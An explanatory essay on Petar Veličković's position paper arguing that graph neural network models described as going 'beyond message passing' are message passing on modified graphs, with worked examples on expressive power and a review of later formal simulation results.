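# Petar Veličković's position paper "Message passing all the way up"

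## Message passing, its limits and the phrase "beyond message passing"

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on data made up of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or junctions joined by roads. Most GNNs use message passing, in which each node repeatedly collects information from the nodes it shares an edge with and uses it to update a vector of numbers. People use these models to recommend products, estimate travel times and screen candidate drugs, and mathematicians have used them in representation theory. The models also have provable weaknesses, and by early 2021 some researchers were calling for models that went "beyond message passing".

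In *Message passing all the way up* (2022), Petar Veličković, of DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, argues that the phrase "beyond message passing" misdescribes most of the models it is applied to. He says these models still send messages between pairs of nodes, and usually change the graph along which the messages travel. Judging this argument requires knowing what plain message passing is and what it cannot do.

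### Graphs, features and order

A graph consists of a set of nodes V and a set of edges E, where each edge is a pair of nodes. The neighbourhood of a node u, written N(u), is the set of nodes that share an edge with u. Each node u also has a feature vector x_u, a list of numbers that might encode, for example, an atom's element and charge. Edges can have features too, but Veličković omits them for clarity.

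A computer has to store a graph's nodes in some order, but that order is arbitrary. Renumbering the atoms of caffeine, for example, doesn't change the molecule. A function that predicts a property of the whole graph, such as solubility, should therefore be permutation invariant, meaning that its output stays the same however the nodes are reordered. If the function makes a prediction for each node, such as whether a social network account belongs to a spammer, it should be permutation equivariant, meaning that its outputs are reordered in the same way as the nodes. Veličković explains in a later survey, *Everything is Connected*, that a model is permutation equivariant if it applies the same local function at every node and that function ignores the order of the neighbours. Message passing is a way to build such local functions.

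### One round, worked by hand

In one round of message passing, every node u computes a new vector h_u from its own features and those of its neighbours:

h_u = φ(x_u, ⊕ ψ(x_u, x_v))  (Equation 1)

The message function ψ takes the features of node u and one neighbour v and produces a message. The aggregation ⊕ combines the messages from all neighbours of u using an operation that does not depend on their order, such as a sum or maximum. The update function φ then combines the result with u's current features. In practice, ψ and φ are usually small neural networks with trained weights that all nodes share.

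For example, three nodes in a row, a–b–c, have the single-number features 1, 2 and 5. The message between two nodes is the product of their features, ⊕ sums the messages, and φ adds that sum to the node's old value.

- Node a has one neighbour, b. The message is 1 × 2 = 2, so h_a = 1 + 2 = 3.
- Node b has two. The messages are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 5 = 10, so h_b = 2 + 12 = 14.
- Node c has one neighbour, b. The message is 5 × 2 = 10, so h_c = 5 + 10 = 15.

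Node b gets 14 whichever message is added first. Node a's new value does not depend on c, because c is two steps away. A second round, using the new values, gives a the value 3 + 3 × 14 = 45, which does depend on c. If c had started at 0, b would have been 4 after the first round and a would have been 15 after the second. In general, after T rounds a node's vector can depend only on nodes within T steps.

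Equation 1 covers all three nested families of GNN layers that Bronstein (2024) describes in *Graphs*, a lecture from an Oxford course on geometric deep learning. In convolutional layers, the graph's structure determines each neighbour's weight. Attentional layers compute the weights from the features of the two nodes, and the most general layers allow any function ψ of the pair. "Message passing" in Veličković's sense therefore includes a large part of the field by definition.

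The same lecture labels the set of neighbours in the equation "computational graph", which usefully distinguishes the graph along which messages travel from the input graph, the one given as data. The two are the same in plain message passing, but Equation 1 does not require this, and Veličković's argument relies on being able to change one without changing the other.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman test and the bound

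Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same up to a renaming of nodes. The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, which dates from 1968, is a quick but incomplete check for this. It starts by colouring every node according to its features. In each round, it then gives every node a new colour based on the node's old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. (A multiset ignores order but counts repeats, so two red neighbours differ from one.) The rule for new colours is injective, meaning that different combinations always get different colours. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic. If the counts never differ, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic.

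The WL test resembles Equation 1, and this resemblance leads to a theorem. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Technion, gives the theorem in its current form. Standard message passing networks cannot distinguish two graphs that the WL test fails to distinguish. Conversely, networks whose aggregation and update functions are sufficiently expressive and injective can distinguish any two graphs that the test distinguishes.

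The first half has a short proof by induction. Suppose that after some number of rounds, any two nodes with the same WL colour also have the same vector in the network. This is true at the start, because the colours encode the features. Now let two nodes receive the same colour in the next round. Since the colouring rule is injective, they had the same old colour and the same multiset of neighbour colours. By assumption, they also had the same vector and the same multiset of neighbour vectors. So ψ produces the same multiset of messages for both, ⊕ combines them into the same result because it ignores order, and φ returns the same new vector. If the colour counts of two graphs match in every round, the graphs end up with the same multiset of node vectors, so any order-independent summary of the whole graph is also the same for both. The proof doesn't depend on the number of layers, their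 width or the training data.

A GNN can match the WL test only under certain conditions. Suppose one node has a single neighbour with feature 1 and another has two such neighbours. Taking the average or maximum of the neighbours' features gives 1 for both nodes, while taking the sum gives 1 and 2. For this reason, the Graph Isomorphism Network, a GNN designed to match the WL test, sums the neighbours' vectors. Bronstein points out that the matching theorem assumes features come from a countable set, which is not the case in many applications, and that distinguishing all multisets of n real numbers requires at least n different aggregators.

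"Expressive power" in this literature usually means only this ability to separate pairs. In *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025) call one model at least as expressive as another if it distinguishes every pair of graphs that the other distinguishes. If a network maps two molecules to the same vector, no prediction computed from that vector alone can label one toxic and the other harmless.

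### Six nodes in a ring, or two rings of three

The standard example of such a pair is a single ring of six nodes (a 6-cycle) and a graph made of two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and every node has exactly two neighbours. Suppose all twelve nodes start with the same feature vector s.

In the first round, each node computes two messages, and since every vector is s, both messages equal ψ(s, s). Every node therefore has the same aggregate, ψ(s, s) ⊕ ψ(s, s), and applying φ to s and this aggregate gives all twelve nodes the same new vector, s′. The same argument applies to every later round, with the new vector in place of s. After any number of rounds, both graphs hold six copies of the same vector, so any order-independent summary is the same for both. With the toy functions used above and s = 1, every node in both graphs goes from 1 to 3, then to 21, then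 to 903.

The graphs differ in whether a node's two neighbours are also neighbours of each other. In a triangle, a signal can return to its origin in three steps, which is impossible in the 6-cycle. But the node cannot distinguish the returning signal from one that another node sent, because all the nodes look alike and messages don't identify their sender.

The failure extends to any two graphs of equal size in which every node has the same number r of neighbours, if all features are equal. It also affects some irregular graphs, such as those of decalin and bicyclopentyl, two molecules with ten carbon atoms each. Decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Both contain two junction carbons bonded to each other, four carbons next to a junction, and four further out. In both molecules, each carbon in the outermost group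 has one neighbour in its own group and one next to a junction. The colours therefore match after every round, even though the rings differ in size.

### Trouble with depth

Two further limitations arise as a network gets deeper. Oversmoothing means that node vectors tend to become more alike with every layer, until they collapse towards a single point. Oversquashing is the loss of information when messages from too many nodes must pass through a bottleneck into one node's vector.

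These problems differ in kind from the WL bound, which holds at any depth. Ito and colleagues note that theoretical comparisons often assume unlimited depth, whereas oversmoothing and oversquashing limit the depth that networks can use in practice. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, extra edges may relieve a bottleneck but still leave two particular graphs indistinguishable. In *Beyond Message Passing*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Michael Bronstein adds that WL results generally don't show how many layers a function needs or how well a trained network will generalise. He also observes that almost no modern GNN still passes messages along the original input graph. If so, the theorem describes a kind of model that practitioners had largely abandoned, though few of them would have said they had given up message passing.

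### How the phrase spread

An influential use of the phrase came in January 2021, as the first heading in *What 2021 Holds For Graph ML?* (Bronstein, 2021), a collection of forecasts from prominent researchers. Under "Beyond message passing", Will Hamilton of McGill University, who had developed the widely used GNN GraphSAGE, cited bottlenecks, over-smoothing and limited representational capacity, and predicted that progress would require "breaking away from the message-passing schemes" then dominant. Hamilton was unsure what would replace them.

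Later in the same article, Thomas Kipf of Google Brain described another trend, the "separation of computation structure from the data structure", in which models determine which nodes to use and which pairs should exchange messages. Veličković built his case on a very similar idea a year later. He also contributed to the article, but wrote about teaching networks to execute algorithms. The article thus contained both a call to abandon message passing and a description of how to keep it on a different graph, but only the call to abandon it became a slogan.

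According to Veličković, the term was then the central topic of debate at a workshop on 7 May 2021 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The organisers' announcement, ICLR's *Geometric and Topological Representation Learning* (2021), gave the workshop the broader aim of breaking down barriers between researchers in topological data analysis, graph learning and manifold learning. Some of the audience were building networks on triangles, rings and larger groups of nodes, so they had an interest in whether such work counted as going beyond message passing.

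In January 2022 Bronstein published another forecast, co-written with Veličković. The Telegram channel Graph ML listed the forecast's eleven themes, which included "Message passing GNNs are still dominating" and the modelling of complex systems with higher-order structures. Veličković names both forecasts, his own included, as places where influential researchers had popularised the phrase "beyond message passing".

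### Where the paper came from and what it asks for

Veličković was teaching a master's course on graph representation learning at Cambridge with Pietro Liò. He writes that the need for the paper arose directly from exchanges with students, in which he saw the harm the phrase "beyond message passing" could do. Newcomers who hear it applied to the best recent models will naturally conclude that they must discard the basic operation to escape its limits, and he objects to that conclusion. His only evidence that students draw it is his own classroom experience, so his claim of harm is weaker than his technical case.

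Veličković posted the ten-page paper on the preprint server arXiv on 22 February 2022. It then went to the next edition of the workshop where the phrase "beyond message passing" had been debated, and ICLR's *Schedule* lists it for a five-minute spotlight on 29 April. He thanks Bronstein, Kipf, Haggai Maron and Christopher Morris, among others, for comments on drafts. Maron and Morris had both designed models that the paper reinterprets.

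Veličković wants researchers to replace "beyond message passing" with "augmented message passing", though he invites better suggestions. He also wants teachers to stop presenting the newer models as a break with message passing. He is "absolutely in favour" of research on more expressive GNNs. He has doubts about the alternative label "higher-order GNN" because it ties the field to a hierarchy of stronger WL tests, which in his view is not always a meaningful measure of expressive power.

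Veličković's request rests on a much larger claim, that pairwise message passing can "in all likelihood" express any function of interest on graphs if one may modify the graph. This does not contradict the WL bound, because the proof about the 6-cycle and the triangles assumes that messages follow the edges of the input graph and that all nodes start with the same features. Equation 1 can separate the two graphs if we relax either assumption, for example by giving each node its own label or adding an extra node for every triangle. But adding those nodes requires finding the triangles first, and Equation 1 has no step that does this.

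## How Veličković recasts the alternatives as message passing

Veličković hedges his thesis with "in all likelihood" because he has no theorem that covers every function on graphs. He sorts the existing methods into six types and explains how Equation 1 could do what each type does, if necessary on a new set of nodes V′ with new neighbourhoods N′. He accepts that pairwise messages on the original graph provably cannot detect some simple substructures or reproduce some interactions among three or more nodes.

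### The master node

His introductory example is the master node, an extra node μ that shares an edge with every other node. It is the standard way to give a network information about the whole graph. In symbols:

V′ = V ∪ {μ}, N′(u) = N(u) ∪ {μ}, N′(μ) = V

This adds one node and n edges to a graph of n nodes, and puts any two nodes within two steps of each other. Equation 1 stays the same. In a footnote, Veličković notes that new nodes or edges often need a tag, an extra feature that marks them as new. The message function ψ can then treat a message from μ differently from one sent along, say, a chemical bond.

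Adding a master node μ does not distinguish the 6-cycle from the two triangles. In both graphs, every original node has two ordinary neighbours and μ, while μ has six neighbours that all look alike. The vectors in the two graphs therefore match after every round, whether or not μ is tagged.

### Added features and altered messages

Feature augmentation and message modulation leave the graph unchanged, so V′ = V and N′(u) = N(u).

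In feature augmentation, a program computes something about the graph in advance and appends the result to the node features. The added feature can be as simple as a random number for each node. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) adds counts of small patterns. For each chosen pattern, such as a triangle, its Graph Substructure Network receives the number of copies that contain each node. Different roles in a pattern, such as the middle and the ends of a three-node path, are counted separately.

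With triangle counts, every node in the two triangles starts with a 1 and every node in the 6-cycle starts with a 0, so the graphs differ before any message passing. Bouritsas and colleagues proved that their network is strictly more powerful than the WL test when it counts any connected pattern except a star, which is a central node joined to all the others, with no other edges. Ring counts also separate decalin from bicyclopentyl.

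Counting the subgraphs is the most computationally demanding step. *Learning to Count Isomorphisms with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the general problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. Trying every group of k nodes in a graph of n nodes takes on the order of n^k steps. However, Bouritsas and colleagues measured running times well below the worst case on real graphs.

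Veličković calls added features "non-binding" because nothing forces the trained network to use them. Message modulation builds the extra information into ψ instead. His main example is the directional graph network, which Dominique Beaini and colleagues published in 2021. It uses an eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which nodes share edges. The eigenvector assigns a number to every node, and these numbers tend to change gradually along edges. *Graph Anisotropic Diffusion* (2022) explains that the difference between the numbers at the two ends of an edge determines the message's weight, which gives messages a direction. Once the eigenvectors are available, each layer takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges, according to *GenGNN* (2022), a hardware design for running GNNs.

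The eigenvector also separates the two test graphs. For the two triangles, the first non-constant eigenvector has one value on one triangle and a different value on the other, so it is the same at both ends of every edge. The 6-cycle is connected, so a non-constant vector must change along at least one of its edges. The eigenvector computation therefore reveals that one graph has two pieces before any message passing starts.

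### Rewired edges

Graph rewiring keeps the node set V but changes the neighbourhoods. The simplest version connects every node to all nodes, so N′(u) = V. Graph Transformers work this way, and training determines how much weight each pair of nodes gets. Each round then takes n² messages however few edges the input graph has, which for the 6-cycle means 36 messages instead of 12. The regular pattern of messages suits current hardware, which partly makes up for the extra work.

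Connecting every node to every other without tagging the original edges makes the two six-node test graphs identical, so no network can distinguish them. Tagging the original edges restores the lost information, but a graph Transformer still needs added features to separate the pair, because in both graphs each node has two neighbours along tagged edges and three along untagged ones.

A more limited rewiring does work. If N′(u) contains every node within two steps of u, each node in the 6-cycle has four neighbours, while each node in a triangle still has two, so summing the messages separates the graphs in one round.

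Veličković also includes methods that choose edges by diffusion or curvature, learn the edges during training, or sample a subset of each node's neighbours. Will Hamilton's GraphSAGE samples neighbours, so by this classification it was already augmented message passing.

### Several copies of the graph

Two graphs that the WL test cannot distinguish may still contain subgraphs that it can. Bevilacqua, Frasca and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks*, therefore turn each graph into a collection of subgraphs, for example by deleting one node at a time, and process the whole collection. Veličković expresses this by making K copies of every node, one for each subgraph, and connecting the copies of the same node:

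V′ = V × {1, …, K}

N′(u, i) = {(v, i) : v ∈ N_i(u)} ∪ {(u, j) : j = 1, …, K}

Here N_i(u) is the neighbourhood of u in subgraph i. Bevilacqua and colleagues delete a node by removing only its edges, so every subgraph still has n nodes.

For either test graph, deleting each node in turn gives six copies of six nodes, or 36 nodes. Each copy loses two of its six edges, which leaves 24 edges within copies. Each original node has six copies, which form 15 pairs, so there are 90 edges between copies. The computation graph thus has 36 nodes and 114 edges in place of 6 and 6. (The formula also links each copy to itself, but this count leaves those links out.)

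Deleting a node from the 6-cycle leaves a path of five nodes, while deleting one from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a single edge. The graphs still match after one round, because each copy contains two nodes with one neighbour, three with two, and the isolated node. In the second round, each end of the path receives a message from a node with two neighbours, while each end of the single edge receives one from a node with only one. With the toy functions from the previous section and a starting value of 1 everywhere, the path ends reach 322 and the ends of the single edge reach 315.

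The 90 edges between copies are not needed for this result, but such edges can help with a different collection of subgraphs. Bevilacqua and colleagues show this with the same two graphs, using a collection of the whole graph and six subgraphs with one edge each. A network that processes these seven subgraphs separately cannot distinguish the 6-cycle from the triangles, but a network that shares information between them can.

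This type requires a lot of computation. *Subgraphormer* (2024) explains that with one subgraph per node, the computation graph has n² nodes. *Balancing Efficiency and Expressiveness* (2025) states that the time per layer is on the order of n² times the largest number of neighbours, and reports that experiments on common hardware were already very challenging for molecules averaging about 151 nodes. Bevilacqua and colleagues reduce the computation by training on a random sample of 5% to 50% of the subgraphs.

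Taken literally, Veličković's graph would require even more computation, because the links between copies grow roughly as n³/2, reaching about 1.7 million for 151 nodes. The original model avoids this by summing the copies of each node once and sharing the total. It also lets a node use its neighbours' vectors summed over all copies. Veličković's graph has no direct link from (u, i) to a neighbour's copy (v, j) in another subgraph, so passing the same information takes extra rounds of messages.

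### Nodes that stand for groups

Other methods treat groups of nodes as units, such as the rings in a molecule. To show that pairwise messages can fall short here, Veličković cites Neuhäuser, Schaub and colleagues (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multi-Body Interactions*. In their model, people hold opinions x and influence each other in groups of three. The pull of j and k on i is

s(|x_j − x_k|) · [(x_j − x_i) + (x_k − x_i)]

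If s decreases as j and k move apart, two people who agree have more influence on i than two who disagree, which is a form of peer pressure. The model reduces to pairwise influences with fixed weights when s is constant, but not in general, because j's influence on i depends on k.

This result applies only to plain sums of pairwise influences. Equation 1 is more flexible because φ can process the sum, so a node with two neighbours could recover both opinions and compute the pull. But one round can fail when a node belongs to several groups. Suppose i has opinion 0 and four neighbours with opinions 0, 0, 1 and 1, and let s(d) = e^(−d). The total pull on i is 2 if each group pairs neighbours with equal opinions, but about 0.74 if each group pairs a 0 with a 1. Node i receives the same four messages in both cases, so one round cannot produce both answers.

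Veličković's solution is to add a substructure node for each group S_1, …, S_K and link it to the group's members:

V′ = V ∪ {μ_1, …, μ_K}, N′(u) = N(u) ∪ {μ_i : u ∈ S_i}, N′(μ_i) = S_i

In the opinion model, each substructure node collects the opinions of its three members in one round. In the next round, node i can compute each group's pull separately. A network for molecules that Matthias Fey and colleagues published in 2020 works similarly, passing messages between atoms and nodes that represent clusters of atoms. The master node is the special case in which one group contains every node.

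This approach adds K nodes and one edge for each membership. With one extra node per triangle, the two triangles become a graph of eight nodes and twelve edges, while the 6-cycle contains no triangles and is unchanged. One round is then enough to distinguish the two graphs. If everything starts at 1, the toy functions give 4 for each original node in the triangles and 3 for each node in the 6-cycle. Triangles are easy to find beforehand, but finding larger patterns can be as hard in the worst case as counting them.

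### What a substructure node can compute

Veličković then argues that a substructure node can compute any permutation-invariant function of its members, whatever model the function comes from. His argument has four steps:

1. The neighbours of μ are exactly the members of its group S, so Equation 1 gives h_μ = φ(x_μ, ⊕ ψ(x_μ, x_v)), with v running over S.
2. If x_μ is fixed, for example at zero, and ⊕ is a sum, this is a Deep Sets model. Deep Sets is an architecture from 2017 that encodes each element of a set separately, adds up the codes and decodes the total. Here ψ is the encoder and φ the decoder.
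3. Under certain conditions, Deep Sets can represent any permutation-invariant function.
4. Therefore Equation 1 can do so at μ.

The first two steps follow from the formula, so the argument depends on the conditions in the third. For these, Veličković cites *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019). *On the Limitations* proves that codes must have at least M entries to represent every continuous function on sets of up to M single numbers, and that M entries are enough.

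We can see why M is enough with a set of three numbers. If each number x is encoded as (x, x², x³), the set {1, 2, 5} has the total (8, 30, 134). No other three numbers have this total, so the decoder can recover the set and apply any function to it.

Finding the maximum of a set of M numbers shows why the total must contain at least M numbers. If the decoder can find the largest element from the total, one can subtract that element's code, find the next largest, and continue until the whole set is known. Each set must therefore have a different total, which is impossible if the encoder is continuous and the total contains fewer than M numbers. Without continuity, a single number would be enough, but the encoder would jump so wildly that no neural network could implement it.

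Some functions, such as the mean, need less width, but the general condition still holds when an approximation is enough. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* that if the width is one entry too small, some functions can't be approximated with a lower worst-case error than by always outputting 0.

Node features are usually vectors, which the 2019 theorem does not cover. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, showed that the required width need not grow exponentially with the number of vectors or their length. Tabaghi and Wang (2023), in *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors*, then proved that 2DN entries are enough for up to N vectors of length D. With ten features per atom, that means 120 entries for a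 ring of six atoms and 3,020 for a master node over 151 atoms. The condition is therefore easy to meet for small groups, though Wang and colleagues caution that the decoder may have to be very complex.

Even with unlimited width, the argument covers only functions of the members' features. A master node on the 6-cycle and one on the two triangles are each a Deep Sets model over six vectors. Since all the vectors are equal, both master nodes compute the same result.

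### Functions that depend on order

Some functions of a group depend on the order of its members. For example, the twist of a chain of four atoms depends on which two are in the middle. In an appendix, Veličković considers functions of n arguments whose order matters and m whose order does not. Here n is the number of ordered arguments, not the number of nodes in the graph. A master node first combines the m unordered arguments into one vector, which leaves n + 1 inputs to process in order.

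He gives two ways to do this. In one, each message is a long vector with its input in a separate slot and zeros in the others. Adding the messages then places the inputs side by side, as in (1, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (1, 2, 5). The vector has to be n + 1 times as wide as a single input. Each input also needs a tag for its position, because the message function has to select the right slot and receives only features.

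The other way is to add a chain of new nodes λ_1, …, λ_(n+1). Each λ_i has two neighbours, the previous node in the chain and the i-th input, except that the last node takes the master node as its input. At every step, Equation 1 combines the result so far with the next input, much as a recurrent neural network processes a sentence one word at a time. After n + 1 steps, the last node can hold the value of the function. The chain avoids the long vector but needs more rounds. It also needs tags to distinguish the previous result from the new input, because both pass through the same message function and are added together.

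### Equivariant layers

The last type starts from the question of which linear layers are possible if renumbering the nodes must not matter. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) answered it in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks* for data in an n × n matrix, with one entry for each ordered pair of nodes.

A linear map from such a matrix to another computes each output entry (k, l) as a weighted sum of the input entries (i, j). If the numbering is arbitrary, the weight can depend only on which of the four indices i, j, k and l are equal. Four items can be divided into groups in 15 ways, so there are 15 basic equivariant maps. They can be built from simple operations such as transposing the matrix, keeping only its diagonal, or copying each row's sum across the row. If the output is a single number, only i and j remain, and they are either equal or different. The two basic invariant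 maps are therefore the sum of the diagonal and the sum of everything else. As *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) points out, the number of basic equivariant maps does not depend on n, so one set of trained weights works for graphs of any size.

To translate these layers, Veličković uses the fact that multiplying by a square matrix is a form of message passing, in which each nonzero entry acts as a weighted edge. Here the messages travel between pairs of nodes, so each pair needs a node of its own. For a basis map with matrix B:

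V′ = V ∪ {e_uv : u, v ∈ V}

N′(u) = N(u) ∪ {e_ab : a = u or b = u}

N′(e_uv) = {u, v} ∪ {e_ab : B_(a,b),(u,v) ≠ 0}

The graph grows from n nodes to n + n², or from 6 to 42 in the worked example. The number of links depends on the map. Transposition needs only one incoming link per pair node, but a layer that uses all 15 maps connects every pair node to every other and to itself. That takes n⁴ links, which is 1,296 for six nodes and about 520 million for 151. Maron and colleagues avoid needing this many links by computing the maps from row, column and diagonal sums.

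These layers do not separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles either. In both adjacency matrices, every row has one diagonal entry, two entries for edges and three for non-adjacent pairs. Each of the 15 maps gives all entries of the same kind the same new value across both graphs. Adding n² nodes therefore does not help distinguish these graphs, although adding two well-chosen substructure nodes did.

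Veličković admits that message passing does not "line up" neatly with the matrix approach in this case, and that the conversion may not be the most practical choice. He still considers it a useful exercise because turning edges into nodes shows a connection to earlier networks that pass messages on line graphs, where each node stands for an edge of the original graph.

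## When one model can stand in for another

Whether a model "can be expressed as message passing" depends on what the translation has to preserve, and Veličković's translations do not all preserve the same things. A substructure node reproduces a group interaction but needs an extra round of messages. The 15 equivariant maps become message passing only on a graph with n² more nodes.

Saying that one model can stand in for another can mean at least three things. One is that pairwise messages can carry out the same computation, giving the same output for the same input, perhaps after more steps. Veličković argues mostly for this. Another is that the message passing version has the same expressive power, meaning that it separates every pair of graphs the original separates. Most theorems are about expressive power, partly because, as Ito and colleagues note, separating graphs coincides with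 notions of approximating functions on them.

In the strictest sense, a message passing version can stand in for another model only if it learns the same function with a similar amount of computation. Expressive power doesn't guarantee this. *Graph Neural Networks can Recover the Hidden Features Solely from the Graph* (2023) points out that analyses of expressive power don't consider whether the solution is too complex for a GNN to learn. The amount of computation can also differ. According to *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2024), the number of messages in a plain layer is proportional to the number of edges, but in k-GNNs, which pass messages between groups of k nodes, it grows exponentially with k.

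### Why the claim needs restrictions

Suppose a program computes each graph's isomorphism class in advance and appends the number of that class to every node's features. A message passing network can then distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs without sending any messages. The program could also run another GNN and append its output. If such preprocessing is allowed, the claim that every model can be expressed as message passing is trivially true.

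In *Distinguished in Uniform*, Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind about positional encodings, which are precomputed features that describe a node's place in the graph. If the encodings differ for any two non-isomorphic graphs up to some size, as the full set of Laplacian eigenvalues and eigenvectors does, then a two-layer neural network with no message passing can approximate any function on graphs up to that size. Rosenbluth and colleagues describe such proofs as implementing "giant look-up tables".

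The same applies to graph Transformers, which rely on added features, or encodings, to tell graphs apart. *Attending to Graph Transformers* (Müller, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) explains that these models can approximate any function if the encodings are strong enough. An ordinary GNN with the same encodings can too, so the expressive power comes from the preprocessing.

This complicates Veličković's category of feature augmentation. He describes these methods as "(partially)" precomputing answers to tasks that GNNs cannot solve, and counts them as trivially expressible by message passing. He is right about the computation that follows the preprocessing, but in the extreme case the preprocessing has already produced the whole answer, leaving nothing for message passing to compute.

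One could limit preprocessing to polynomial time, as Li, Großmann and Wolf (2024) do in *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations*. They also require that isomorphic graphs stay isomorphic after preprocessing. They tested nine transformations on two collections of graph pairs that plain message passing cannot separate, one with 600 pairs and a harder one with 400. Adding a master node separated no pairs in either collection. Giving each node the size of its surrounding subgraph let the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) separate all 600 pairs in the first collection, but only 41 in the second.

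Polynomial time is still a loose limit, because a program could run any polynomial-time GNN in full and append the result. Ruling this out requires a limit tied to the model that message passing is supposed to replace.

### Simulation under two restrictions

Jogl, Thiessen and Gärtner (2023) provide such a limit in *Expressivity-Preserving GNN Simulation*. They cite Veličković's paper as "a similar high-level idea" but object that it does not formally define simulation and has too few proofs. In their view, the general claim is meaningful only if the transformation is in some sense close to what the original GNN does.

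They trace the technique back to at least 1997, when the logician Martin Otto showed that the ordinary WL test on a transformed structure can replace the k-dimensional WL test, which is stronger and colours ordered groups of k nodes. *A polynomial time parallel algorithm for graph isomorphism using a quasipolynomial number* (2020) contains a similar theorem. For k = 3 and a six-node graph, the transformed graph has 6³ = 216 nodes, one for each ordered triple, and triples that differ in one position are neighbours. Each triple's starting colour records which of its members share an edge. The two triangles contain 12 triples whose members are all adjacent to one another, and the 6-cycle contains none, so the starting colours already distinguish the two graphs. Christopher Morris and colleagues implemented k-GNNs this way in 2019 and called it simulation.

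Jogl and colleagues start with a set of objects, which may be nodes, triples, copies of nodes or rings, together with their features and one or more kinds of neighbourhood. A transformation R turns this structure into an ordinary graph, subject to two restrictions:

- R must build the graph without using the objects' features. It may then only append those features to the new nodes and edges.
- R may take at most time proportional to one layer of the model it helps to simulate.

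These restrictions prevent R from running the original model for many layers in advance. But R's time limit depends on the original layer, so if that layer uses triangle counts, R may count triangles too. Simulation therefore keeps any precomputed answers the original model already used, but cannot add new ones.

Let φ be one layer of the original model, and let X and X′ be any two structures it can process. Strong simulation means that for every t, if t rounds of the WL test on R(X) and R(X′) give two objects the same colour, then t layers of φ also give them the same colour. Weak simulation instead compares t layers of φ with ζt rounds of the WL test, where ζ is a fixed whole number, so strong simulation is the case ζ = 1. Some message passing networks match the WL test in every round, so the same guarantee holds for them.

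Both definitions concern expressive power. To make the outputs match as well, Jogl and colleagues limit the size of the graphs and add a network large enough to memorise which output belongs to which vector. The added network is again a look-up table, so the theorem doesn't show how easily a network would learn the function.

### The AMP class

Jogl and colleagues then define a class of layers they named AMP, after Veličković's term. A layer in the class can use an object's colour, its features and fixed constants. It can collect these from all neighbours of one kind as a multiset, place several results side by side, and apply any function to them.

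Message passing can strongly simulate every layer in the AMP class. The transformed graph has one node per object and an edge wherever two objects exchange messages, and each edge is labelled with the kind of neighbourhood. The proof is by induction, like the one for the WL bound, except that the colours also depend on the edge labels. The simulation sends the same number of messages per round as the original.

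The theorem covers eleven published models, including k-GNNs, the Graph Substructure Network of Bouritsas and colleagues, and the version of Bevilacqua and colleagues' network that processes subgraphs separately. It proves that these models only pass messages on a modified graph, and the translation requires no extra rounds.

The AMP class is narrower than Veličković's category, which includes random node features, GraphSAGE's random sampling and networks that learn their edges during training. The AMP class excludes these because R is deterministic and cannot use features to choose edges.

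### Where one round is not enough

Strong simulation does not cover two operations. In nested aggregation, a node collects summaries that its neighbours computed from their own neighbours within the same layer. In non-pairwise message passing, a node receives ordered groups of colours, such as (colour of a, colour of b).

The proof uses a situation much like the opinion model in the previous section. A node x must respond to two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}. In one structure, a and b are squares and c and d are circles. In the other, each group has one square and one circle. Nested aggregation distinguishes the structures in one layer, because x receives one summary per group.

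If R turns both structures into graphs, it builds the same edges for both because it has no access to the shapes. It also cannot label one group "first" and the other "second", because the groups are interchangeable and R must not depend on an arbitrary order. In one round, x therefore receives two squares and two circles in both structures. Similarly, with ordered pairs, R can mark which element comes first in each pair, but across the pairs, each position still contains one square and one circle in both structures.

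A second round solves the problem. Each group gets an intermediate node, with edges from its members and an edge to x. For ordered groups, labels on the incoming edges record each member's position. In the first round the intermediate nodes collect their members' colours, and in the second they pass the result to x. Suppose squares count as 0 and circles as 1, and each intermediate node adds up its members' values, squares the total and sends it to x. Then x receives 0 + 4 = 4 in the first structure and 1 + 1 = 2 in the second. Jogl and colleagues prove that this construction gives weak simulation with ζ = 2 for both operations.

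They nevertheless conclude that these operations are "fundamentally different from the message passing paradigm" and recommend them to researchers who want to go beyond standard networks. That conclusion is too strong if it means that message passing cannot reproduce them, since their theorem shows that it can in twice as many rounds. The conclusion also depends on the first restriction, because if R could read the shapes, it could attach each group's contents to x directly.

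The impossibility theorem doesn't count against Veličković's main claim, because he never said the two models would match at every layer. His substructure nodes need a second round to return their results, and his chain for n ordered inputs takes n + 1 steps. The two-round construction is essentially his substructure node with a proof added. The theorem does limit what he can mean by "an equivalent architecture", since the translation can keep the output but may need ten rounds for a five-layer model.

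A layer can appear to need the extra rounds when it doesn't. K-hop networks, for example, collect information separately from nodes at each distance from 1 to K, which looks like a nested aggregation. But the distances have a natural order, so a layer can place the K summaries side by side instead. Jogl and colleagues use this to prove that strong simulation works for K-hop networks.

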